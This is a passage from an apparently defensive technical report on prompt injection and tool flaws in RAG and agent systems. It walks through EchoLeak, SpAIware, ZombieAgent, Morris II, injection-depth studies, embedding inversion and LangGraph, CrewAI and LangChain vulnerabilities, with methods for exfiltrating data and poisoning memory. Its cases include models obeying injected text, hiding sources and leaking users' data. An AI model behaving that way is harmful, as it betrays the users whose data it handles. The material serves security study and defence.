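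Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites from its answers, but not links written in a less common notation. A link would still have required a click, so the researchers used the same notation for an image, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft's Content Security Policy blocked images from domains that weren't on its allowed list, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

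The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, although they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe some reported changes and propose further ones:

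| Link | Control that failed or was missing | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Email reaches the model | Injection classifier | Proposed: detectors that developers keep updating |
| Email mixes with private files | No rule kept outside text apart from internal data | Reported: options to stop Copilot using external messages in some contexts |
| Answer contains an outside address | Link removal | Reported: removal of the missed link style and of embedded images from incoming content |
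| Browser sends the data through Teams | Content Security Policy | Proposed: a stricter list of domains, and a proxy that loads only approved images |
| Answer hides its source | Source citations | Proposed: a notice when an answer draws on external content |

Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and didn't reproduce the attack, so their assessment of which defences would have stopped it is theoretical.

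They also describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, which is too broad a claim. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also started with an email and made Copilot search the inbox, but the user had to click a link to release the data. Willison, in a short post with the same title as Ravia's, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main advances were that it sent data out without a click and used an email that could match many ordinary questions.

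A browser fix wouldn't protect every product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent collect inbox data and visit the attacker's address itself. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither a browser's image rules nor monitoring by the user's company would necessarily have caught it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

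### Trend Micro's database tests

Some agents retrieve records from an ordinary database instead of searching by meaning. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a 2025 study by Park for the security company Trend Micro, examined this design with Pandora, an agent the company built for the study. The company connected Pandora to Chinook, a database that stood in for an application with both users' own records and restricted data. Pandora classifies a question, uses a model to translate it into SQL, runs the query and uses a model to summarise the result.

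The first attack targeted the generated SQL. Pandora's prompts included an instruction not to reveal restricted tables, and a direct request for employee records failed. Park then worked out the name of the employee table and gave the model invented examples that linked the logged-in user's name to restricted tables. The model treated the user as authorized to see them and wrote the forbidden query. This was direct injection because the attacker was the user.

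TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a support agent whose database account could read a table of login tokens that customers couldn't. Only the agent could stop a customer from getting the tokens, and an instruction in a prompt can't reliably enforce an access rule. The database could have refused the query if the agent's account had been limited to the customer's rights.

In Park's second scenario, the attacker is a customer who writes instructions in a feedback or delivery field. Later, a service representative asks for that customer's purchase record. The query is harmless, but its result brings the instructions into the summarising prompt. The model then writes a phishing email that looks like an internal security notice instead of a summary, and the agent's mail function sends it to other staff. Without that function, the representative would only have received a strange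 summary.

The third scenario, vector store poisoning, uses a cache that matches questions to stored titles by similarity. An attacker submits a title with instructions in the accompanying content, and the application saves both with the title's embedding. When another user asks about a similar title, the cache returns the attacker's entry and the summarising model follows its instructions. The entry stays in the cache, so it can affect many users. Instructions stored in an agent's memory can have a similar effect, but the attacker here needs only a public form and a cache that doesn't check who wrote its entries.

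Trend Micro designed both the agent and the attacks, so the study shows what this kind of system allows but not how many commercial products are built this way.

### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

A vector store usually keeps source texts beside their embeddings, so a thief who copies the whole store can read the texts directly. Embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its embedding, matters when an organisation stores the embeddings alone or sends them to another service, believing that nobody can recover the text from them.

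Early researchers recovered only unordered sets of words from embeddings, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. One model first guesses the text from its embedding. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and revises the guess, repeating until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

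In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the method on newer commercial models, with up to five rounds of revision. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. Ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The corresponding rates for Mistral's mistral-embed were 31.6%, 18.5%, 9.9% and 7.0%.

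Those health-related texts were prompts about health topics, not patient records. Many may have followed predictable patterns, such as questions about symptoms, which would make them easier to guess. The study also didn't measure how often the method recovered names or numbers, which may be what an attacker wants most. Chunks in a real store often run to several paragraphs, and results for one-sentence texts don't show how much of a longer chunk an attacker could recover. However, the researchers used a limited search and one training run per model, so a more determined attacker might do better.

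The attack takes some preparation. Elaasar and Lopes assumed that the attacker knows which model produced the stolen embeddings and can submit text to it, as any paying customer of a commercial model can. Training took about two and a half days on five graphics processors for the OpenAI model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several methods and finds that all need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. One newer method, Zero2Text, needs no training or leaked pairs but still queries the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method for attackers who can't query the model, so withholding access to it isn't a complete defence.

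Changing the stored numbers is another possible defence. Developers can add random noise, but this may distort the similarities that the search relies on. Another proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by normalising the embedding, which means dividing it by its length. If the embedding is *d* and the secret number is *s*, then *sd* / |*sd*| equals *d* / |*d*| for any positive *s*. The search still works because cosine similarity also ignores length, so the multiplication doesn't hide any of the information the search uses. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings access controls and deletion rules suited to the text they came from.

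### Repairs to the store

Permission filters are the main defence against one user reading another's documents, but they would not have stopped EchoLeak. They check the reader's rights, and the employee was entitled to read both the email and the private files. The attack used the employee's access for the benefit of the email's author.

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) recommends narrower permissions and sensitivity labels, which can keep marked files out of Copilot's summaries. Ravia believes no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. These positions are compatible because, although labels might have reduced the data in the prompt, an attacker could still have stolen whatever was left, such as the chat history.

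Separate stores for each tenant are safer than one store with tenant labels, because a developer who forgets a filter in one search can't expose another company's documents. Separate stores also stop a passage planted by one tenant from reaching the others. But they cost more to run and don't protect against hostile text inside a tenant's own data. In EchoLeak, the email arrived in the victim's mailbox by the normal route, so the attack never crossed a tenant boundary within the store.

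A provenance label records where a passage came from. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting content into levels of trust and drawing each answer from only one level, with internal documents as the default and outside material used only when the user asks for it. If ordinary software applies that rule before the search, a stranger's email can't enter a prompt about internal projects, however well it matches the query. But employees often need answers that combine internal and outside material, such as whether a customer's complaint fits the company's refund policy.

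Labels are much weaker when the application only shows them to the model. In Microsoft's Spotlighting technique, the application marks or encodes outside text and tells the model not to obey it. Microsoft says this lowers the probability of an attack but does not guarantee protection. Warnings may also backfire when the retrieved text contains false facts. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, the share of HotpotQA answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61%. This result comes from one wording on one small model, but it is a reason to test such warnings before relying on them.

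Provenance can also get lost. If an employee pastes a customer's message into an internal report, a label based on the report's author marks the message as trusted. Closed support tickets have the same problem because they mix a stranger's words with the staff's answers.

Restricting who can write to the store can keep out both planted instructions and planted facts. The support company could index only solutions that staff have written and checked, not raw tickets. Since one planted passage is often enough, occasional reviews or a limit on the number of submissions would leave much of the risk. An email assistant can't restrict writing this way, because strangers have to be able to reach the inbox. It has to rely on rules about which messages may share a prompt with private files, and on limits to what its answers can load or send. In a statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx,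 Google says Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, which blocks the route EchoLeak used to send data out, even if a hostile email has already reached the model.

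## How agent loops and memory extend an injection

An agent loop adds each tool result to the input for the next decision, so one injected passage can influence several actions. If the agent also saves the attacker's instructions to memory, they can influence later sessions.

### One injected passage over three turns

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant about a late refund. The vector store contains an attacker's closed ticket on the same subject, with instructions to look up contract prices and email them to an outside address.

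1. The model requests a search for late refunds. The store returns the refund policy and the attacker's ticket.
2. The model follows the instructions in the ticket and requests a search for contract prices. The sales team uses the same store and nobody has built a permission filter, so the search returns passages from contracts.
3. The input now contains both the instructions and the contracts. The model requests the mail tool, with the contract text as the message and the attacker's address as the recipient, and the software sends it.

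The model can then answer the refund question normally, so the customer has no reason to complain.

If the agent had stopped after a single reply, the attacker could have used only the passages that the first search returned. The loop let the injected text direct the agent to fetch more data and then act on it. The attacker didn't need to know what the contracts contained. The search had to find the hostile ticket only once, because the application kept it in the input for the following turns.

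### The injection-depth study

An injection can influence only the turns after it arrives. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how an injection's success depends on the turn at which it arrives. The study used 20 office tasks, four for each of five attacks: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, raising permissions and deleting data. Each task had a planned sequence of three simulated tools.

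Rashidi added the attacker's instructions to one tool's result and left the others unchanged. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a request to a tool that could act on it. Rashidi first tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a limit of five turns.

| Position of the injected result | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Success rate |
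|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

As with a planted document, the success rate is how often the agent reaches the text multiplied by how often it then complies. That gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 for the first position and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 for the second.

Much of the decline came from agents finishing early. In one run, the user asked about the week's meetings. The agent read the calendar and answered without opening the contacts tool, which contained the injection. Placing an injection later offers little protection when the task requires the agent to continue to that step. In the file tasks, the agent had to find a document and then open it. The attack succeeded in two of four runs at the first position and three of four at the second.

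Agents that reached the text also complied less often at later positions, down from 67% at the first to 29% at the third. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may establish the task more firmly, but only seven runs reached the third position. Those runs may also have involved different kinds of tasks from the ones that ended early. Rashidi inferred whether an agent had reached the text from its number of tool calls, and this inference can be wrong if the agent used the tools out of order.

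The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weak evidence about longer jobs, because no task needed more than three tools. For *ECLIPSE*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test set in which 96.7% of tasks involve at least five tool calls, but their attacker is the user and also alters the tools' descriptions, so their results don't supply the missing evidence.

Rashidi repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack succeeded at any position. In 9 of the 20 first-position runs, Haiku called no tools at all. In one of these, it answered the question about the week's meetings without opening the calendar, which avoided the attack but served the user poorly. In the other 11 runs, it called a tool but did not follow the injected instructions.

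Rashidi warns that attackers' success rate against Haiku would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if Haiku had to use tools every time. The data don't support that, since Haiku resisted in all 11 runs where it did use them. But by the study's interval method, so few runs are compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 26%.

The study also tested limits of three, five and seven turns on GPT-4o-mini. It varied the total allowed, not the number left when the injection arrived. The attack success rate at the first position was 60%, 60% and 65%, respectively, and the rates at the second and third positions didn't change. An attack needed only one call to read the instructions and another to act on them, so three turns were enough.

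The wording of the injection may have mattered more. At the first position, a plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 runs, while text that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15. Rashidi reports no statistically significant effect of wording, but compared each version only with the original, which claimed authority and succeeded in 12. Comparing 15 with 5 directly on the same test gives a *p*-value of about 0.004, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. These results come from one small, older model, so they aren't reliable estimates for current agents.

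### Persistence through retrieval and through memory

Brodt and colleagues call persistence retrieval-dependent when the instructions are stored in an email or document that a search must retrieve, and retrieval-independent when they are stored in the product's long-term memory, which the application adds to every session.

Suppose a search finds a planted email in 5% of sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance that the email enters at least one prompt over 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. On average, the email enters one of the 20 prompts, while an instruction in memory enters all of them.

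Brodt and colleagues write that memory guarantees reactivation. It guarantees that the text returns to the prompt, but the model may still ignore it.

Instructions saved in memory also need separate clean-up. Deleting a planted email removes its instructions, provided that the application also deletes the indexed copy. But once the model has written the instructions into memory, deleting the original web page or file has no effect on them. In the support example, the attacker could use the ticket to tell the assistant to save a note about how to handle refunds. The note would then appear in the prompt for every ticket, including those unrelated to refunds.

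### SpAIware

OpenAI introduced long-term memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and released it widely that September. It saves users from repeating facts about themselves in each new conversation. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a prompt injection could write to this memory.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* is Rehberger's own account of his reports to OpenAI. In May 2024, he reported that an injection could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June, he sent a demonstration that combined a planted memory with data theft.

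The demonstration worked against ChatGPT's macOS app. ChatGPT read a web page with hidden instructions and saved them as a memory. From then on, it sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply it gave. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that the leak could continue into future chats because each new chat loaded the same memory.

OpenAI repaired the app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247, though TechSpot describes the repair as partial. According to SC Media, Rehberger urged users to keep checking their stored memories. That advice seems sensible, since the security company Tenable reported another way to plant memories, through ChatGPT's web search, in December 2024, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*.

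OpenAI's different responses to Rehberger's reports make some sense if it judged each by its immediate result. A false memory alone changes what ChatGPT writes, but combined with a way to send data out, it allows continuous theft. However, the first report already described a flaw that anyone could combine with a new way to send data out, as Rehberger did a month later.

### ZombieAgent

ChatGPT later gained connectors, which let it read services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes how its researcher Zvika Babo combined connectors with memory. He reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on December 16. Radware published the work on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026).

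OpenAI had already tried to keep connectors and memory apart. Once ChatGPT used a connector in a chat, it couldn't use memory afterward, so an email read through a connector couldn't be used to change memory. ChatGPT also couldn't open an attacker's web address that came from memory. But it could still read memory first and then use a connector, and a file that the user shared directly could still change memory.

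The persistent attack began with such a file. When the user gave it to ChatGPT, the instructions in it made ChatGPT store two rules. One made ChatGPT read a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions there whenever the user sent a message. The other made it save any sensitive information that the user shared. The user had to share the file only once for the rules to apply in every new chat.

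ChatGPT got the attacker's web addresses from the email, so the memory entry didn't need to contain them. This setup might also have let an attacker change the instructions by sending a new email with the same subject, but Radware doesn't describe testing this.

OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, a technique earlier attacks had relied on. To get around this, Babo supplied fixed addresses that each stood for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by visiting them in sequence. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser.

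Radware also showed that memory poisoning can cause harm even when no data leaves the system. In one test, its researchers changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Blocking every outside address would not have prevented this harm.

The news aggregator Particle News reports that OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT from opening links found in emails, with some exceptions. This makes the theft harder but doesn't address the writing of false memories.

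### Spread between agents and users

An injection can spread if an agent writes the attacker's text somewhere another agent will read it. The support assistant might summarise a hostile ticket and copy its instructions into the summary. If the application indexes closed tickets, the sales assistant may later retrieve that summary, which appears to come from the support team.

The first demonstration of an AI worm was Morris II, in March 2024. It targeted email assistants that use RAG. A hostile email entered the assistant's store, and a later search brought it into a prompt. Instructions in the email made the model copy them into an outgoing email. The recipient's assistant could then store that email and repeat the process. Brodt and colleagues list data theft and spam as the results.

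The attack works only if the recipients use an assistant that stores incoming mail and searches it when writing replies. The search also has to return the hostile email, the model has to copy the instructions accurately enough for them to work again, and the message has to go out without anyone noticing the extra text.

These conditions determine whether a worm spreads or dies out. Suppose an infected assistant emails 20 new people, 25% of whom use a vulnerable assistant. A later search retrieves the email in 30% of those cases, and the model copies it in half of those. Each infection then produces an average of 20 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks because the average is below 1. In a laboratory test where every recipient uses the same vulnerable assistant, the average rises to 3. Such a test can therefore prove that the worm copies itself without showing how far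 it would spread among real users.

Researchers later tried other channels. Prompt Infection, in October 2024, spread between agents in one system after a web page, PDF or email had brought in the first copy. AgentHopper, which Brodt and colleagues date to December 2025, moved between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. A repository stores the instructions and delivers them to the next developer's assistant, so one infected file can make the injection both persist and spread. Brodt and colleagues list the outcome as "exponential spread", which describes what the mechanism could do rather than an outbreak among real developers.

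ZombieAgent spread in a simpler way. The hostile email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which mailed the same message to each one. The server copied the message rather than ChatGPT, though Brodt and colleagues classify this as self-replication. Shutting down the server or blocking its messages with a mail filter would therefore stop the spread. The spread also required each new victim to connect an inbox to ChatGPT and ask it to do something there.

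### The LangGraph flaws

An attacker can also target an agent's saved state directly. LangGraph is an open-source framework for building agents that keep state over many steps. At each step it saves a record of the agent's state, called a checkpoint, so that the agent can resume later. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in this checkpoint system.

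| CVE | Flaw | First repaired release |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQL injection in the SQLite checkpoint store | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1, December 10, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Query injection in the Redis checkpoint store | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2, February 20, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe deserialisation of checkpoints | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1, March 5, 2026 |

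Porat also advises users to update the main langgraph package to 1.0.10 or later to get the fix for deserialisation, the process of turning stored bytes back into objects that a program can use. Developers can store checkpoints in databases such as SQLite and Redis.

Porat combined the SQLite flaw with the deserialisation flaw to run code on the server. Some applications let users search an agent's history with a filter, such as a user name or step number. LangGraph pasted the filter's field names directly into an SQL query, so an attacker could write a field name that added a fake checkpoint to the query's results. When LangGraph deserialised that checkpoint, it would call any Python function named in it, including one that runs system commands.

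The deserialisation flaw was much less useful on its own. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) reproduces an advisory that calls it a "post-exploitation" issue, because the attacker needs write access to the checkpoint store. With the SQL injection, the attacker no longer needed that access, because the invented checkpoint existed only in the query's results.

The advisory also states that LangGraph's developers knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. When the advisory was published in March 2026, LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, had already fixed the SQL injection, which Porat considers enough to break the chain. But teams that had not installed the December update still had both flaws. The Hacker News (2026) lists severity scores of 7.3 for the SQL injection and 6.8 for the deserialisation flaw.

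The attack worked only if a team hosted LangGraph itself, used the SQLite store and let users control the history filter. Redis users who met the other two conditions faced a similar query injection, but Porat demonstrates code execution only through SQLite. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) includes a March 6 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation of the deserialisation flaw.

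This chain needs no prompt injection because the attacker's input goes from a web request to a database query and then to the code that loads checkpoints. The language model never reads it, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have stopped the attack. Injection could play a part if a developer gave an agent a tool for searching its own history and let the model choose the filter's field names. Text in a ticket might then make the model supply the hostile filter, though Porat doesn't report such a case.

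An attacker who takes over the server can reach the agent's passwords, access keys and conversation records, as well as the customer systems it uses. Express Computer says prompt injection, by contrast, typically affects individual interactions. SpAIware and ZombieAgent are exceptions. But an attacker who can run code on the server no longer needs the model to follow injected instructions, and can also edit saved states to control what the agent reads next.

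### Repairs for loops and memory

A limit on turns mainly restricts how much an attacker can do. It didn't make attacks less successful in Rashidi's tests, where an attack took only two calls. But ZombieAgent sent data one character at a time, so a low limit on web requests would have stopped the theft early. Such a limit would also interrupt legitimate research that requires opening many pages.

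Rashidi proposes checking only the first tool result for injected instructions, plus the second in file tasks. The number of checks therefore doesn't grow with the length of the task, and 12 of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini came from the first result. But the study tested each position equally often, whereas an attacker who knew about the check would choose a later position. Rashidi acknowledges that in file tasks an attacker could get around a check on the first result alone by using the second.

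Separating planning from untrusted content is a stronger defense. In a plan-then-execute design, the model uses the user's request to choose its tools and their order before it reads any outside content. Software then holds the agent to that plan. In the refund example, the plan might be to search the manuals and reply to the customer, so the hostile ticket could not add a search for contracts or an email to a stranger.

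Brodt and colleagues note that injected text may still influence the details of a planned action. If the plan includes sending an email, the text might change the message, and also the recipient's address unless software locks it. The attacker can also delay the effect, as in the Google Assistant attack, where the instructions took effect only after the user sent another message. By then the assistant was making a new plan with the injected text in its context. To prevent this, the application would have to keep earlier tool results out of later planning too.

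The design also assumes that the request is trustworthy. This is reasonable for an employee's personal assistant, but at a support desk the request is a ticket written by a stranger. A company running a support desk would have to write the permitted plans in advance and let the model choose among them. That works for refunds and password resets, but less well for unusual problems that need several rounds of investigation.

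The most useful time to check a memory is before the model saves it. Brodt and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm changes to long-term memory, although people may approve requests by mistake or out of habit. A confirmation would help more if it showed the exact text to be saved and its source. A user who had asked for a file summary would then have reason to question a new rule about reading certain emails.

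Users can remove a planted instruction by reviewing saved memories, as Rehberger advised, but by then the attacker may have collected weeks of conversations. The instruction may also look harmless. Radware made its instructions appear legitimate, and a user could mistake a rule to check a particular email for a preference they had forgotten.

Giving memory entries an expiry date limits the damage from an injection nobody notices. If planted instructions disappear after 30 days, they can't affect a session in the third month. But they could cause the agent to save them again before they expire, so the expiry date should be counted from when the outside text first arrived. Brodt and colleagues also discuss frequently resetting the whole memory, which is more reliable but removes the continuity users want.

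A stricter rule would prevent an agent from changing its memory in any session where it has read outside content. OpenAI partly applied this rule by separating connectors from memory, but the separation failed because shared files were an exception. Removing that exception would stop ChatGPT from remembering useful facts from a user's own documents, such as the dates in a travel booking, though the user could still type them into the chat.

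Software can slow a worm like Morris II by comparing what the model read with what it wrote and blocking suspiciously similar text. Brodt and colleagues note that this defense acts only after the first infection and needs regular updates as attackers change their methods. It may also flag ordinary email replies, which often quote the previous message. It would have missed ZombieAgent's spread, because ChatGPT sent out a list of addresses and the attacker's server sent the copies.

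## How connected tools turn an injection into data theft or code execution

The agent loop lets injected text influence a series of decisions, but the damage comes from the tools that carry out those decisions. The severity depends on what each tool is permitted to do and how carefully its code handles the model's requests.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the company gives its support assistant an order-lookup tool that uses a single database account, which can read every customer's orders. A customer can't query the database directly, but can write a ticket that makes the model look up somebody else's order. The database returns the record because the tool's account has permission to read it. The customer gets data they had no right to see, even though the tool and the database both worked correctly.

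The tool has acted as a confused deputy, because the database checked only the application's permission to read the record and no other component checked the customer's.

In ordinary software, a developer can fix this by sending the user's identity with each request and applying that user's rights. This is harder with a model, because its request may depend on any text in its input, including a stranger's email or a chunk from the vector store. The application can identify the logged-in user, but it can't reliably determine which passage led to the request. In the NCSC article, David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

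An attacker can sometimes do more with a tool than it was designed to do. A tool that reads product manuals offers only those files, but the program behind it may be able to open any file on the server. If the tool works correctly, an attacker who steers it can read only the manuals. A bug in the tool can let the attacker take other actions that its credentials and server permit.

### Three kinds of tool weakness

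| Weakness | Example | What the attacker's text supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works as designed but has too much authority | A mail tool that accepts any recipient | The recipient and the message |
| The tool has an ordinary bug | A file reader that doesn't check where a file is | A path outside the intended folder |
| The tool's description or package is malicious | A tool whose description tells the model to send it private data | The injection itself, in the description |

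The fixes differ too. A developer can restrict an over-powerful tool's rights and correct a buggy tool's code, but should remove a malicious tool. A scan for known bugs would not flag the mail tool, because it has no bug.

### How a model's argument reaches an ordinary bug

A tool's arguments might include a file name or a web address. The application may check that an argument has the right type, but a dangerous file name is still text, so it passes. This leads to the same kinds of bugs that attackers exploited in websites long before language models existed.

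| Bug | What the tool does with the argument | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Adds a file name to the name of a folder | The combined path leads out of the folder to another file |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Fetches a web address from the application's server | The server contacts an internal machine that outsiders can't reach |
| SQL injection | Pastes text into a database query | The database treats part of the text as a command |
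| Command injection | Pastes text into a command for the operating system | The machine runs an extra command |
| Unsafe deserialisation | Turns saved data back into program objects | The data determines which objects the program creates |

Web developers have learned to distrust the arguments passed to a function because an attacker usually sends them directly. When an agent's model supplies the arguments instead, a developer may trust them because they think of the model as part of the application. An injection then gives the attacker indirect control of a function that no outsider could call before.

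SSRF is especially useful to attackers when an application runs on a cloud machine. Cloud providers run a metadata service that answers requests from programs on the machine and can supply an access token for the machine's account. An attacker who gets a tool to request that token might be able to use other cloud services as the application.

### The CrewAI flaws

CrewAI is an open-source framework for building systems in which several agents share a task. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026, note VU#221883) describes four flaws that Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported.

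Two of the four flaws concern the Code Interpreter Tool, which runs Python code for an agent. It normally ran the code in Docker, which isolates a program in a container with limited access to the rest of the machine. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it switched to SandboxPython, a weaker sandbox that code could escape. The other two concern tools that fetch web addresses and read files.

| Flaw | What it allows alone | What injection adds | CrewAI's repair |
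|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275: escapable fallback sandbox | The agent's code runs with weak isolation | The attacker influences what the code does | Removed the Code Interpreter Tool |
| CVE-2026-2287: no proper check that Docker is still running | The tool switches to the weak sandbox during operation | The attacker's code can reach that sandbox even if the developer relied on Docker | Removed the Code Interpreter Tool |
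| CVE-2026-2286: SSRF in the RAG search tools | The tools can fetch content from internal and cloud services | The attacker influences the address | Added a check on web addresses |
| CVE-2026-2285: file reading without path checks | The JSON loader can open files elsewhere on the server | The attacker influences the path | Added a check on file paths |

The second column is partly an inference, because the CERT Coordination Center focuses on attacks that start with direct or indirect injection. But none of the flaws does much harm while the agent writes sensible code and requests sensible files. An injection supplies the hostile argument that each flaw needs.

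The four vulnerabilities look more like alternative next steps after a prompt injection than successive steps in one attack, although CERT/CC describes an attacker "chaining the vulnerabilities together". Someone who can already run code on the server has little need for a faulty JSON loader to read its files. The file and address flaws are in tools other than the Code Interpreter Tool, so an agent with those tools might have been vulnerable without the interpreter, even though CERT/CC describes the attacks as requiring it.

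CrewAI partly disputed the Docker flaw, saying that the tool checked for Docker before each run and that its documentation described the fallback. It also acknowledged that users may expect Docker isolation throughout and that the switch happened silently. The silent switch matters more, because a user who has read the documentation still won't know when Docker has stopped working.

CrewAI first planned to block more modules in the sandbox and to consider an option to "fail closed", refusing to run code when the proper isolation is missing. By May 20, 2026, it had removed the interpreter and advised developers to use an external sandbox. The main text of CERT/CC's note still has the March warning that no complete patch exists, but CrewAI later stated in the same note that current releases fix all four flaws. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting crewai-tools package* (2026) lists crewai-tools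 1.14.0a4 as the first fixed version for CVE-2026-2287.

NVD's *CVE-2026-62240* (2026), published in July, describes a flaw in a CrewAI function called validate_url. CrewAI had given the same name for its SSRF repair, so that repair apparently needed fixing too. The function looked up where a web address led, checked the result against a blocklist and then returned the original address. But the address could redirect to an internal machine, or lead somewhere different by the time the tool used it. Version 1.15.1 corrected the flaw.

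### LangChain's CVE-2025-68664

In the CrewAI cases, the attacker's text reaches a flaw through a tool's arguments. In LangChain, a framework from the company behind LangGraph, the text could reach a flaw through the model's response, without any tool call.

Frameworks save responses so that they can resume conversations, log events or reuse earlier answers. LangChain adds a reserved marker to the objects it saves, so that it can recreate them later. GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) explains that LangChain did not treat ordinary data specially if it happened to contain the same marker. An attack could then proceed as follows:

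1. Injected text makes the model produce a response with attacker-chosen data in one of its extra fields, such as the one for metadata.
2. LangChain saves the response without recording that this data is ordinary data.
3. When LangChain loads the response, it mistakes the data for one of its own objects and recreates that object.
4. The recreated object can contain a secret from the application's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

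The fourth step worked because LangChain filled in such secrets by default. The attacker still needed a way to receive them. According to Cyata (2025), the application might return the recreated object to the attacker, for example in the message history. The company also found an approved type of object that contacted a web address when LangChain created it, so even an attacker who never saw the model's replies could have received a secret through that request.

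Attackers could create only objects on LangChain's approved list. Cyata found no way to run code just by getting LangChain to load the data, but code execution was possible if the application later used a recreated template in a particular way. The confirmed danger of the flaw is therefore mainly the theft of secrets. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists different severity scores from GitHub and NIST.

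The advisory lists 12 patterns of use that could expose an application, including an older method of streaming events and some kinds of message history. Cyata cites about 847 million total downloads to show the framework's scale. That figure gives little idea of how many applications were vulnerable, because one team may download a package thousands of times through automated builds, and many applications never used the affected functions.

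Attackers could also exploit the LangChain flaw without injection, because an application could save hostile data that a user had supplied directly. A model that resisted injection would have blocked only one of these two routes. The LangGraph chain was slightly different because the model played no part in it.

LangChain versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, released in December 2025, corrected how LangChain handled the marker. They also stopped loading secrets by default and shortened the list of objects LangChain would recreate, so a future mistake with the marker should expose less.

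GitHub's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), published in May, describes a way around LangChain's corrected marker handling and several older functions that still accepted too many kinds of object. An application was vulnerable through the older functions only if it passed them structured data from outside without reducing it to a fixed format. An attacker could then, for example, plant false messages in a saved conversation. LangChain fixed these problems in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 and began retiring the older functions.

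### Is the framework or the application at fault?

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to answer this in 2025 by building the same investment assistant twice, once with CrewAI and once with Microsoft's AutoGen. The assistant had three agents. One dealt with the user and passed on tasks, one read financial news, and one managed a portfolio. Both versions had the same instructions, language models and tools.

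The team ran nine attacks on both versions. Three extracted information about the application itself, such as its instructions and the formats of its tools. The other six reached data or systems beyond that:

| Attack | Weakness it used |
|---|---|
| Reading an internal website | The web reader could contact any address |
| Stealing credential files | The code interpreter could read a shared folder that contained them |
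| Stealing a cloud access token | The code interpreter could contact the metadata service |
| Copying other users' transactions | A database tool had an SQL injection bug |
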